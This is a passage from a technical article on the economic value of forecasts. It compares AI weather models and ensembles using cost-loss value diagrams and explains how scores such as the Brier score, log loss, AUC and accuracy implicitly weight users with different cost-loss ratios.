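GenCast introduced the value diagram to AI research on global weather forecasting, and later papers on global models have followed it. *MW-Nowcast* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier use of the diagram for DGMR, an AI model that predicts rain over the next 90 minutes.

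Price and colleagues compared 50-member ensembles from GenCast and ECMWF on the weather of 2019. For heat so extreme that a given place experiences it about once in seven years, GenCast's potential value one day ahead was 1.9 times that of ECMWF's ensemble for users with a ratio of 0.05. For tropical cyclones and a ratio of 0.01, GenCast's advantage was 11% one day ahead and 38% three days ahead, and it was larger at five days. For these cyclone results, the researchers scored each model against its own record of where cyclones had been. When they scored both against ECMWF's record, GenCast was ahead only beyond the first day.

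GenCast and ECMWF's ensemble both give probabilities, so comparing them shows which probabilities are more useful but not what users gain from having probabilities. Almeida and colleagues come closer to measuring that gain. They started with Aardvark Weather and added noise at the stage where the network estimates the state of the atmosphere from observations. They also randomly switched off some of its connections at the stage where it steps that estimate forward in time. Seven variations at each stage gave 49 ensemble members. They then retrained the network briefly and tested it on 337 forecasts from 2018.

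At day 1, the ensemble had value for users with cost-loss ratios (C/L) between 0.01 and 0.89, compared with 0.06 to 0.56 for Aardvark's original single forecast. This is the value realised by simulated users who protected when the fraction of members predicting the event was at least their C/L. Both ranges include the Singapore–Melbourne flight, at 0.117, but only the ensemble's includes the raisin growers, at 0.03. If the growers faced the same events, they would have lost money by following the single forecast.

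The ensemble also had more value at the peak of the curve, and its advantage lasted longer. Averaged over six weather variables, the peak value at day 10 was 0.32 for the ensemble and 0.07 for the single forecast. The events had a base rate of about 0.1, so the user at the peak should act at a probability of about 10%. A single forecast may not predict the event until it is much more likely than that. In the example with model B, a threshold of 0.5 cuts the value to a user with a ratio of 0.1 from 0.60 to 0.43. Price and colleagues explain that AI models trained to minimise squared error tend to produce blurred averages of the possible outcomes at longer ranges. Because such averages rarely reach extremes, the problem may well grow with the range of the forecast.

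Some of the improvement came from the retraining, which reduced the error of the average forecast by 11%. But the results for about 30 weather stations in the Pacific suggest that probabilities help even without better accuracy. There, the ensemble's average temperature forecast was up to 13% less accurate than the original single forecast at days 2 to 4, yet the ensemble had the higher peak value.

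Forecasts of strong winds at weather stations were a partial exception. At day 1 the ensemble had the higher peak value, 0.34, but it had value only for ratios from 0.04 to 0.25, while the single forecast had value up to 0.28. Users with ratios between 0.25 and 0.28 were better off with the single forecast. Calibrated probabilities would not have harmed them, so miscalibration is the likely cause. At day 1 the observed wind was weaker than in all 49 members in 6.6% of cases, compared with the 2% expected from a calibrated ensemble. A plot of potential value could have hidden this loss.

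*Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (January 2026) compares three systems that give probabilities: GEM-2 (from the forecasting company Salient), FGN (the successor to GenCast), and ECMWF's ensemble. GEM-2 had the most value for short-range temperature forecasts, while FGN was better one and two weeks ahead, especially for rain, wind and upper-air pressure.

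All the models struggled with those last three variables at ratios below 0.01, for at least three possible reasons. The weather may rarely be predictable enough to bring the chance of an event below 1%, in which case a low-ratio user should always protect. The ensembles may have too few members to measure such small chances, or their probabilities may be miscalibrated near zero. The paper doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also says it follows GenCast's calculation, which would give potential value, but describes using each cost-loss ratio as the decision threshold, which would give realised value.

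MW-Nowcast, a Microsoft model, predicts heavy rain up to six hours ahead from radar images. Wang and colleagues tested it against two ensemble methods and one single-forecast model, using 4,000 radar sequences from each of three regions. In the United States, MW-Nowcast had positive value over a broad range of cost-loss ratios at four and six hours, while the other methods' value was close to zero. These are potential values from ensembles of only four members. The researchers also selected the test sequences for severe weather, so the base rate was higher than in everyday use, where the value curve would peak at a lower ratio.

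| Study | Forecasts compared | Value reported |
|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Richardson | ECMWF ensemble and single forecast | Realised, by the rule described |
| Richardson | ECMWF ensemble and control run | Realised, by the rule described |
| Price and colleagues | GenCast and ECMWF ensemble | Potential |
| Almeida and colleagues | Aardvark as an ensemble and as a single forecast | Realised |
| *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* | GEM-2, FGN and ECMWF ensemble | Unclear |
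| Wang and colleagues | MW-Nowcast and three other methods | Potential |

### Why low-ratio users need large ensembles

An ensemble with M members can give probabilities only in steps of 1/M. With 50 members, the smallest probability above zero is 2%. Users with ratios of 0.015 and 0.004 therefore have to follow the same rule, which is to protect if any member predicts the event. With four members, as in the MW-Nowcast tests, the same applies to everyone with a ratio below 0.25.

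The more serious problem is that an ensemble can assign zero probability to an event that might well happen. If the event's true chance is p and the ensemble's M members are independent draws from the right distribution, the chance that none of them predicts the event is (1 − p)^M.

| Members | True chance 2% | True chance 5% | True chance 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 92% | 81% | 41% |
| **10** | 82% | 60% | 11% |
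| **50** | 36% | 8% | Below 0.1% |
| **200** | 2% | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

The institution with a cost-loss ratio of 0.004 should protect itself when the chance of being closed by snow is 2%. If it relies on a 50-member ensemble, it will go unprotected on 36% of such nights, each time saving $4,000 but accepting an expected loss of $20,000. With 200 members, it would go unprotected on only 2% of such nights.

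Users with mid-range ratios are much less exposed to this kind of error. For someone with a ratio of 0.5, a 50-member ensemble is likely to lead to the wrong action only when the true chance is close to 50%. The wrong action then adds little expense, because protecting and not protecting cost almost the same on average.

Large ensembles matter more for rare events, because forecast probabilities are usually low and the value curve peaks at a low ratio. The extreme heat in the GenCast study has a base rate of roughly 0.01%, so the curve peaks at a ratio of about 0.0001. The lowest non-zero probability that a 50-member ensemble can give is 0.02, which is 200 times larger.

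According to Richardson, a substantially larger ensemble can bring significant gains if most users have low ratios, even though the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, changes little beyond 30 to 50 members. GEM-2's developers found almost no difference between 52 and 200 members in the model's skill at predicting extremes, which seems at first to conflict with this. They measured that skill with the 95% quantile, the level that the weather has a 5% chance of exceeding, and with the 5% quantile for low temperatures.

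Ben Bouallègue and colleagues show how such a test relates to particular users. Someone with a ratio of 0.1 can protect whenever the 90% quantile for rain is above zero, which means the chance of rain is above 10%. In general, a user with ratio α needs the quantile at 1 − α. A test at the 95% quantile therefore applies to users with a ratio of 0.05, and 52 members can resolve a probability of 5% reasonably well. That test does not show whether 200 members would help a user with a ratio of 0.01 or 0.004.

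AI models have reduced the computing needed for large ensembles. GenCast takes about eight minutes to produce a 15-day forecast on a single specialised chip, and many chips can produce ensemble members in parallel. However, it takes its starting conditions from a limited set produced by a conventional weather model. A larger GenCast ensemble would have to reuse them, so Price and colleagues did not try to estimate how an unlimited ensemble would score. Extra members reduce the error from drawing too few samples, but they don't correct a model whose runs are too similar to one another. If such a model gives an event almost no chance when the real chance is 1%, adding members will make its estimate more consistent but no more accurate.

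## Which users a single score counts

Most evaluations of a model report a single number, such as accuracy or the Brier score, instead of a value curve. Each common score is a weighted average of users' losses over a range of cost-loss ratios, either directly or after rescaling. The choice of score therefore determines how much each user counts, and the same forecasts can do well on one score and badly on another with different weights.

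### Excess expense

The weights are easiest to see in terms of excess expense, which is what a user spends beyond the expense of perfect foresight. Per unit of loss, a false alarm has an excess of α, the price of protection that turned out to be unnecessary. A miss has an excess of 1 − α, because the user suffers the full loss but perfect foresight would also have meant paying α. For a yes-or-no model, the average excess per case is:

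R(α) = α(1 − o)F + (1 − α)o(1 − H)

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) call this quantity regret and use it to compare the scores that machine-learning researchers report. For model A and a user with a ratio of 0.1, R is 0.036. In the earlier example, this user faced a $100 loss and spent $4,600 over 1,000 cases, compared with $1,000 under perfect foresight. The difference is $3.60 per case, or 0.036 of the loss.

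### Accuracy

At a ratio of 0.5, a miss and a false alarm both have an excess of 0.5, so R is half the error rate. This means that:

Accuracy = 1 − 2R(0.5)

Accuracy measures excess expense only for users with a ratio of 0.5. Model A is right in 88% of cases, while a model that always predicts "no" is right in 90%. The second model is better for a user at 0.5, who should never protect, but it is worthless to the user at 0.1, who gets a V of 0.60 from model A.

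Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer may lead to death and a false alarm may lead to treatment that causes erectile dysfunction. Ranking screening models by accuracy implies that erectile dysfunction is half as bad as death to every patient.

### The Brier score

Suppose that a model states a probability s for one event, and that many users with ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1 each protect if s exceeds their own ratio. Their average excess expense depends on what happens:

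- If the event happens, users with ratios above s are unprotected, and each has an excess of 1 − α. The integral of 1 − α from s to 1 is (1 − s)²/2.
- If the event doesn't happen, users with ratios below s have paid for unnecessary protection, and each has an excess of α. The integral of α from 0 to s is s²/2.

Either way, the result is half the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. Averaging over all cases gives half the Brier score, so the Brier score is twice the average excess expense of users spread evenly over all ratios.

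Flores and colleagues omit the factor of 2 from this result in their main text, although the proof in their appendix includes it. A simple example shows that the factor is needed. If an event has a base rate of 0.2 and the model always gives a probability of 0, the Brier score is 0.2. Each user's excess is 0.2(1 − α), which averages 0.1, half the Brier score. The *Technical Note* (2011) proves that the area under the Brier curve equals the Brier score, which is consistent with this result because the curve's vertical axis is already twice the excess expense. The missing factor doesn't change how models rank.

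The assumption that users are evenly spread matters much more. All the real ratios listed earlier are 0.125 or lower, but 87.5% of the Brier score's imaginary users have ratios above that. Price and colleagues consider ratios of about 0.01 to 0.2 typical for severe weather, and only 19% of the imaginary users fall in that range.

*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) discusses an event with a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0% has an expected Brier score of 0.1, which is better than the 0.1125 for a forecast of 25%. On the user-based interpretation, this is because the 0% forecast leads users with ratios below 0.1 to the wrong action, while the 25% forecast does so for users with ratios between 0.1 and 0.25, who are more numerous if ratios are evenly spread. For a user with a ratio of 0.02, however, only the 25% forecast leads to the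 right action.

### Log loss

Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the outcome. It can also be derived by integration, but with a weight of 1/(α(1 − α)) on each ratio. If the event happens, the weighted excess of an unprotected user is 1/α, and its integral from s to 1 is −ln(s). If the event doesn't happen, the integral is −ln(1 − s).

Log loss gives a weight of 4 to users with a ratio of 0.5 and 251 to users with a ratio of 0.004, such as the institution facing closure by snow. A dollar of excess expense therefore counts about 63 times as much for the institution as for a user at 0.5 with the same potential loss. Log loss gives nearly equal total weight to the ranges 0.001 to 0.01, 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.5. The Brier score gives the third range about 44 times the weight of the first.

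As α approaches 0 or 1, the weight grows without limit. A model that gives zero probability to an event that then happens has an infinite log loss, however well it predicts everything else. This would be a serious drawback for a 50-member ensemble, which often gives a probability of exactly zero.

Weighting the users differently produces a different score. Schervish proved in 1989 that every proper scoring rule corresponds to some choice of weights. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives an accessible version of the proof and extends the result from probabilities to estimates of other quantities. The same weights apply when developers use such a score as a training loss.

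### The area under the ROC curve

The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold a user could set on a model's output. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen event than to a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting half. It depends only on how the model ranks the cases, so it does not measure calibration.

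In 2009 the statistician David Hand showed that the AUC also implies a set of weights. If the model is calibrated:

AUC = 1 − (average of R(s) over all cases) / (2o(1 − o))

Here s is the probability the model gives in each case, and R(s) is the excess expense of a user whose ratio equals s. Model B gives a probability of 1% in 60% of cases, so 60% of the weight is on a ratio of 0.01. The rest is split with 24% on 0.1, 10% on 0.25, and 3% each on 0.6 and 0.9. The average of R(s) is 0.0198, which gives an AUC of 0.89.

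The weights depend on a model's probabilities, so comparing two models by AUC means judging them by different populations of users. Hand objects that how serious a missed cancer is shouldn't depend on which model a hospital is testing. Flores and colleagues add that calibrated scores average to the base rate, which doesn't indicate how serious errors are, since rare outcomes are often the most serious.

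*Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2011) defends the AUC by changing the assumption about how users act. It assumes that ratios are evenly spread and that users ignore the stated probabilities. Each user instead protects in a fixed share of cases, starting with the highest scores, so someone with a ratio of 0.1 protects in the top 90%. The expected loss is then a linear function of the AUC, and the assumed mix of users is the same for every model.

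One example compares two models on the same data. A naive Bayes model, a simple type of classifier, had the better AUC (0.79 against 0.67), but a decision tree had the better, lower Brier score (0.24 against 0.33).

| How users set the threshold | Expected loss, naive Bayes | Expected loss, decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| **Always 0.5** | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| **At their own ratio** | 0.328 | 0.231 |
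| **By share of cases** | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranked cases well but gave poor probabilities, so its users did best by relying on the ranking alone. The same rule would work badly for model B, which is calibrated. Over 1,000 cases, a user with a ratio of 0.1 and a $100 loss would spend $9,100 by protecting in the top 90% of cases, but $4,600 by following the probabilities.

The AUC makes more sense when a fixed budget limits the number of actions, as when a hospital allocates intensive-care beds. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, shows that the AUC gives equal weight to acting on the top 10% of cases, the top 20% and so on. He proposes a measure weighted by the decision maker's own probability of acting at each score, which would keep the weights the same for every model.

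Models B and C show what each score can detect. Model C, the overconfident one, gives 0.1% instead of 1% and 99% instead of 90%.

| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5** | 93% | 93% |
| **AUC** | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| **Brier score** | 0.0562 | 0.0565 |
| **Log loss** | 0.198 | 0.211 |
| **V for the institution facing closure** | 0 | −1.00 |

The overconfidence doesn't change accuracy or AUC. It worsens the Brier score by 0.5% and log loss by 6.5%, while the institution's excess expense doubles.

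### The Brier skill score

Meteorologists usually convert the Brier score into a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for a forecast that always gives the base rate:

Brier skill score = 1 − (Brier score) / (o(1 − o))

Palmer and Richardson write that the skill score equals the average economic value over all cost-loss ratios, and credit the result to a 1966 paper by Murphy. More precisely, the skill score is the total saving of all users divided by the total they could have saved with perfect foresight, assuming the users' cost-loss ratios are evenly spread and they all have the same potential loss L.

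The no-model policy has an excess expense of min(α, o) − oα, which is also the most that a forecast could save the user. The integral of this excess over all ratios α is o(1 − o)/2. The same integral for the model is half the Brier score. The halves cancel in the skill score, which is therefore the fraction of the total excess that the model removes.

A ratio of totals isn't the same as an average of ratios. With a $100 loss and 1,000 cases, model B saves the following for three users:

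| Cost-loss ratio | Saving | Possible saving | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.02** | $600 | $1,800 | 0.33 |
| **0.1** | $5,400 | $9,000 | 0.60 |
| **0.5** | $1,500 | $5,000 | 0.30 |
| **All three** | $7,500 | $15,800 | 0.47 |

The mean of the three values of V is 0.41, not 0.47, because it gives no extra weight to the user at 0.1, who has the most to save. Over all ratios from 0 to 1, model B has a Brier skill score of 0.38 and a mean V of 0.28, so estimating the skill score from the average height of a value curve would give the wrong answer.

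The distinction also affects estimates of monetary savings. Palmer and Richardson extend the argument to the continuous ranked probability skill score, one of ECMWF's headline measures, which combines Brier scores for every possible rainfall threshold. They write that if perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, doubling this score from 0.1 to 0.2 would raise the actual saving from €10 billion to €20 billion. They call the framework idealised, and the figures depend on users' ratios being evenly spread. If most of the money at stake belongs to users with low ratios, the saving could be quite different.

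### Two scores for the same rain forecasts

Richardson reports two very different skill scores for ECMWF's five-day ensemble forecasts of more than 20 mm of rain in a day, an event with a base rate of 0.02. The Brier skill score was 0.06, which suggests that the forecasts were nearly useless. The ROC skill score, which is 2 × AUC − 1, was 0.65.

The Brier skill score is low because most of the possible saving it counts belongs to users with high ratios. For an event with a base rate of 0.02, users with ratios below 0.02 account for only 2% of the total possible saving. Users with ratios above 0.125 account for 78%, and those above 0.5 alone account for about a quarter of the total. A five-day forecast rarely makes heavy rain more likely than not, so it can save users with high ratios very little, even if it distinguishes a 1% chance from a 10% chance well.

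The ROC skill score reflects a different group. It equals the peak of the value curve for a yes-or-no forecast and is always somewhat higher than the peak for probability forecasts. The peak here was about 0.6, so a user with a ratio near 0.02 could get more than half the value of perfect forecasts, while most of the users in the Brier average got little or nothing.

Richardson suggests treating the two scores as lower and upper bounds on the value of the forecasts. These bounds are reasonable for a mixed group of users, but not for an individual. Someone with a ratio of 0.5 may get no value, which is less than the lower bound. The upper bound also holds only if users know how to correct any miscalibration.

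### How much the assumed users matter

In *A skill score based on economic value for probability forecasts*, Wilks (2001) considered whether a value curve can be reduced to a single number. He found that the result can depend "very strongly" on the assumed distribution of cost-loss ratios among users. He also showed that ROC curves are insensitive to bias in the probabilities, so they reflect potential rather than actual skill.

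The effect can reverse a ranking. The table shows the total saving from the yes-or-no versions of model B with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, as a fraction of the possible saving, for two groups of users with equal losses.

| Users' ratios | Threshold 0.2 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Evenly spread from 0 to 1** | −0.33 | 0.22 |
| **Evenly spread from 0 to 0.1** | 0.27 | −0.18 |

The version that saves money for each group is worse than no model for the other group, even though the forecasts and events are the same for both.

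The assumed distribution of users can also affect how a weather centre spends its computing budget. Richardson weighted a skill score towards users with low cost-loss ratios and found, for an event with a base rate of 0.01, potential benefits from ensembles of several hundred members, well beyond the size at which the Brier skill score levels off.

### The dispute over the Brier score in medicine

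*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) argues that doctors shouldn't use the Brier score to choose between tests. One of its examples is surgery for a cancer that may have spread to the lymph nodes. Removing the nodes is fairly harmless, but leaving diseased ones behind leads to a recurrence. A sensible threshold for removing them is therefore a low probability of spread, perhaps 5%.

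In the example, 20% of patients have diseased nodes and two tests are possible. The sensitive test has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 50%, while the specific test has a hit rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The last column of the table gives the average excess expense for ratios from 0.05 to 0.20.

| Test or policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Average excess expense |
|---|---|---|---|
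| **Sensitive test** | 0.41 | 0.169 | 0.059 |
| **Specific test** | 0.14 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| **Treat everyone** | 0.80 | 0.158 | 0.100 |
| **Treat nobody** | 0.20 | 0 | 0.175 |

The Brier score ranks the specific test first and rates treating nobody above using the sensitive test. Net benefit at a threshold of 5% correctly ranks the sensitive test first. These Brier scores treat a positive result as a probability of 1 and a negative result as 0. When Assel and colleagues instead used the actual chance of disease after each result, the specific test still scored better, at 0.117 against 0.139 for the sensitive test.

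A similar pattern appears in a published study of Zika infection. A test that detected 81% of infections but gave false alarms for 42% of uninfected people had a much worse Brier score than one that detected 29% of infections but gave very few false alarms.

Assel and colleagues attribute the problem to the Brier score's dependence on how common the disease is. Flores and colleagues attribute it to averaging over thresholds that no clinician would consider. The second explanation is more precise. The sensitive test is better for every user with a ratio below 0.2, and the specific test is better for everyone above it. The Brier score averages over users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the specific test is better for 80% of them.

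### Scores bounded to plausible ratios

Flores and colleagues propose keeping the Brier score but averaging only over a plausible range of ratios, from a to b. The calculation replaces any probability below a with a, and any above b with b, an operation known as clipping:

clip(z) = max(a, min(b, z))

With y as the outcome (1 or 0) and s as the stated probability, the average excess expense of users in the range is:

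average of R(α) = average of [(y − clip(s))² − (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a))

This formula comes from the same integrals as the ordinary Brier score, but with limits at a and b. Suppose the range is 0.05 to 0.20 and a model gives a 60% chance of an event that doesn't happen. Clipping turns 0.6 into 0.2 and the outcome of 0 into 0.05. The formula gives (0.04 − 0.0025)/0.3, or 0.125. This is the average ratio of the users in the range, all of whom paid for unnecessary protection.

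The published formula again lacks the 2, so Flores and colleagues' figures for the two tests and two policies are twice those in the table above. For treating nobody, they report 0.35 instead of 0.175.

The bounded score ranks the sensitive test first, as net benefit does. Unlike net benefit at 5%, it ranks treating everyone below the specific test, because treating everyone becomes steadily less attractive as the ratio approaches 0.20. Flores and colleagues also reran Assel and colleagues' simulation of risk models, but did not reproduce it exactly. In their version, the model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score than the one that underestimates risk, which shouldn't happen with a proper scoring rule and didn't happen in the original.

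The bounded score depends on several assumptions:

- Users' ratios are evenly spread between a and b, and nobody is outside that range.
- All users have the same potential loss, and only the cost of protection differs.
- Protection costs the same whether or not the event happens.
- Users take the stated probabilities at face value and act at their own ratio.
- The base rate is the same in use as in the test data.

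The first assumption can hide harm. Models B and C get identical bounded scores for any range between 0.01 and 0.90, because clipping removes the only differences between them. The institution with a ratio of 0.004 would have no warning that model C doubles its excess expense. Flores and colleagues prove the related property that a bounded score gives no incentive to state an accurate probability when the true probability is outside the range.

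Some researchers prefer a range of thresholds to a more detailed distribution because clinicians can usually say which thresholds are too low or too high. Hand proposed the H-measure, which uses one fixed distribution of costs for every model, but the version he recommended gives most weight to cost ratios near 0.5. Other researchers have suggested centring the distribution on a ratio chosen by experts, who would also have to say how widely the ratios vary.

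The two sides are closer than the dispute suggests. Assel and colleagues say they have no general objection to the Brier score and have used it in the early stages of building models. Both approaches require someone to name the plausible thresholds. They differ mainly in whether to look at net benefit across that range or average the excess expense into one number. If one model is better throughout the range, both methods will select it. If the curves cross within the range, the average does not show that some users would be better off with the other model.

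Flores and colleagues also apply the bounded score to breast cancer risk models, where it reverses the ranking given by the ordinary Brier score. Hoessly recommends the less drastic change of reporting calibration and a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit, alongside the usual score.

### Scores in published research

Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to find out which scores researchers reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML); FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability; and CHIL, which covers machine learning in health. The percentages are shares of the papers with yes-or-no classifiers.

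| | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| **AUC** | Below 25% | Below 25% | 78.8% |
| **Area under the precision-recall curve** | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

Fewer than 15% of the papers reported proper scoring rules such as the Brier score or log loss. The most common score at ICML and FAccT counts only users with a ratio of 0.5. The most common score at the health conference weights users in a way that depends on the model.

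The figures for accuracy and AUC are probably about right, since a second language model gave similar results and the researchers checked a handful of papers by hand. The figures for rarer scores are less certain. The researchers instructed the first model to look for Brier scores and net benefit but left both off the list of names it could use in its summary, so the survey may have missed some papers that reported them.

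## When the better-scoring model is worse for some users

A model can have a better overall score than its rival and still be the worse choice for some users. Some of them may still save money, but less than they would with the rival. Others may be worse off than with no model at all. Studies that compare two models often leave out the option of using no model, so they can show that a model is less valuable than its rival but not that it does harm.

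### Two models whose value curves cross

Suppose the provider of model A replaces it with model D, a yes-or-no model that predicts the same event less often. The base rate is still 0.1. Model D has a hit rate of 0.4 and a false alarm rate of 0.01, compared with 0.7 and 0.1 for model A.

| Per 1,000 cases | Model A | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| **Hits** | 70 | 40 |
| **Misses** | 30 | 60 |
| **False alarms** | 90 | 9 |
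| **Accuracy** | 88% | 93.1% |
| **Brier skill score** | −0.33 | 0.23 |

Model D looks like a clear improvement on model A. The Brier skill scores in the table treat a "yes" as a probability of 1 and a "no" as a probability of 0, which penalizes model A heavily for its many false alarms. But model D still scores higher, 0.29 to 0.24, when each output is replaced with how often the event actually followed it.

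The relative economic value (V) of the two models depends on the user:

| Cost-loss ratio | V of model A | V of model D |
|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 0.27 | −0.28 |
| **0.1** | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| **0.27** | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| **0.5** | −0.20 | 0.31 |

A user with a ratio of 0.05 pays $5 for protection against a $100 loss. Over 1,000 cases, always protecting costs this user $5,000, following model A costs $3,800 and following model D costs $6,245. With model D, the user buys protection 111 fewer times than with model A, which saves $555, but is unprotected in 30 more events, which costs $3,000. When the provider switches from A to D, the user goes from spending $1,200 less than always protecting would cost to spending $1,245 more.

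The curves cross at α = 30/111, or 0.27, because a user who follows model A pays for protection 111 more times than with model D and avoids 30 more losses. The extra payments are worth making if α is below 0.27, so those users do better with model A, while users with a higher α do better with model D.

The switch affects users differently depending on their ratios:

- Between 0.036 and 0.063, model A saves money and model D does harm.
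- Between 0.063 and 0.27, both models save money, but model A saves more.
- Between 0.27 and 0.44, both save money, but model D saves more.
- Between 0.44 and 0.82, model A does harm and model D saves money.

Neither model is useful to users outside these ranges. Model D is therefore useful to a wider range of users than model A, and a provider could reasonably prefer it. But all the real ratios listed earlier are below 0.27, so none of those users would gain from switching to model D if they faced this event.

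For model D, the event follows 6.3% of "no" outputs and 82% of "yes" outputs. The provider could prevent the harm by publishing these frequencies, since a user with a ratio of 0.05 would then protect every time and get a V of zero. This is still worse than the 0.27 from model A, because calibrated probabilities can't add information that is missing from model D's outputs.

### When one model is at least as good for every user

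In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out a condition, called sufficiency, for when one experiment is at least as informative as another for every possible decision. DeGroot and Fienberg applied it to forecasters in *The Comparison and Evaluation of Forecasters* (1983), and Ehrendorfer and Murphy applied it to simple probability forecasts of the weather in *Comparative Evaluation of Weather Forecasting Systems* (1988).

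One model is sufficient for another if someone who sees only the first model's outputs could imitate the second by changing some of those outputs at random. For example, suppose a user keeps 80% of model A's "yes" outputs and turns the rest into "no", and also turns 13.3% of its "no" outputs into "yes". The result has these rates:

- Hit rate: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.133 × 0.3 = 0.6
- False alarm rate: 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.133 × 0.9 = 0.2

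Model A is therefore sufficient for any model with a hit rate of 0.6 and a false alarm rate of 0.2. No user could prefer such a model, because anyone who has model A can produce outputs just as good by adding noise to model A's outputs.

Models A and D fail this test in both directions. To lower model A's false alarm rate from 0.1 to model D's 0.01, a user would have to discard nine-tenths of its "yes" outputs, which would cut its hit rate to 0.07, compared with model D's 0.4. To raise model D's hit rate to model A's 0.7, a user would have to change half of its "no" outputs to "yes", which would raise its false alarm rate to about 0.5, compared with model A's 0.1. Since neither model can imitate the other, each must be better for some users.

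For an event that either happens or doesn't, the value diagram is a complete test of sufficiency, because one model is sufficient for another exactly when its potential value is at least as high at every cost-loss ratio. The test also covers users with more than two possible actions, because their expenses can be broken down into those of a mixture of simple cost-loss users. In Palmer and Richardson's comparison, ECMWF's ensemble had more value than the single forecast at every ratio, as one would expect if the ensemble were sufficient for the single forecast.

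A model that gives calibrated probabilities isn't always sufficient for one that gives only "yes" or "no". Model B is sufficient for model A, because a threshold of 0.2 reproduces model A's outputs, but it isn't sufficient for model D. Model B has a better Brier score (0.056, compared with 0.064 for model D's calibrated version), but users with ratios between about 0.45 and 0.68 do better with model D. At a ratio of 0.6, V is 0.225 with model B and 0.265 with model D. Model B doesn't harm these users, but they need to pick out a small group of cases in which the event is very likely, and model D is better at that.

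Sufficiency concerns the information in a model's outputs, not whether users interpret them correctly. In *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, Doswell and Brooks imagine a forecast service that is always wrong. A sensible user could do very well by preparing for the opposite of each forecast. Similarly, the overconfident model C is sufficient for model B because both sort cases into the same five groups, yet it harms the institution facing closure by snow. A guarantee that covers every user therefore requires calibration as well as sufficiency.

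In many pairs of models, as with A and D, neither model is sufficient for the other. A proper scoring rule still ranks the two models, but the ranking depends on how the chosen rule weights users. When one model is sufficient for the other, the ranking agrees with sufficiency. *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion* (DeGroot, 1987) discusses both sufficiency and scoring rules as ways of comparing well-calibrated experts.

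When more than two outcomes are possible, ranking forecasts by accuracy doesn't generally rank them by value. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* gives the example of a fruit grower who has three ways to respond to three possible states of the weather, including frosts and freezes. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* extends the link between scores and sufficiency to more than two outcomes, but the link to any one user's savings is weaker than with two.

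### How much one accuracy figure reveals

Because sufficiency often fails, users need to know what they can infer about a model's value from its accuracy alone. According to Doswell and Brooks, Murphy and Ehrendorfer found in 1987 that each level of accuracy corresponds to a single value only under several simplifying assumptions. Otherwise, the same accuracy is compatible with a range of values. A plot of the lowest and highest possible value at each level of accuracy is called an accuracy-value envelope.

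The envelope is easy to work out for a yes-or-no model. Suppose the base rate is 0.1 and the model is 93.1% accurate, so it makes 69 errors in 1,000 cases. For the user who pays $5 to protect against a $100 loss, each false alarm wastes $5 and each miss wastes $95. The 69 errors cost this user $345 if they are all false alarms and $6,555 if they are all misses. Perfect foresight would save $4,500 over always protecting, so V ranges from −0.46 if every error is a miss to 0.92 if every error is a false alarm.

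| Accuracy | Lowest V at ratio 0.05 | Highest V at ratio 0.05 | V at ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **88%** | −1.13 | 0.87 | −0.20 |
| **93.1%** | −0.46 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| **96.7%** | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.67 |

At a ratio of 0.5, the envelope shrinks to a line because both kinds of error are equally bad and only their total matters. At a ratio of 0.05, the envelopes overlap so much that knowing one model is 88% accurate and another is 93.1% accurate barely helps the user decide which one to follow.

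Ehrendorfer and Murphy found that accuracy alone can't generally establish whether one forecasting system is sufficient for another unless it exceeds "some relatively high critical value". For a yes-or-no rival to model A, that value is 96.7%, or at most 33 errors in 1,000 cases. Even if all 33 were misses, every user who benefits from model A would do at least as well with the rival. Model D's accuracy is 93.1%, well below the critical value.

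In a 1993 essay on what makes a forecast good, Murphy wrote that a forecast's value may not rise steadily with its quality unless one accounts for the several aspects of quality. Doswell and Brooks give a simple case. If forecasters measure accuracy by the hit rate, they can improve it just by predicting the event more often. A user mainly concerned about false alarms would then get less value from forecasts that score as more accurate. Doswell and Brooks also think it unlikely that most users would gain from a fall in accuracy, as long as the measure of accuracy is reasonable. This seems right as a rule of thumb, though a minority of users may still be better served by the less accurate forecasts.

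### Forecasts that say "yes" too often

In 1,000 cases, the event happens 100 times and model A predicts it 160 times. Forecasters call the ratio of predictions to occurrences the frequency bias, which is 1.6 for model A and 0.49 for model D. Not every user needs a bias of 1, where the model predicts the event as often as it happens.

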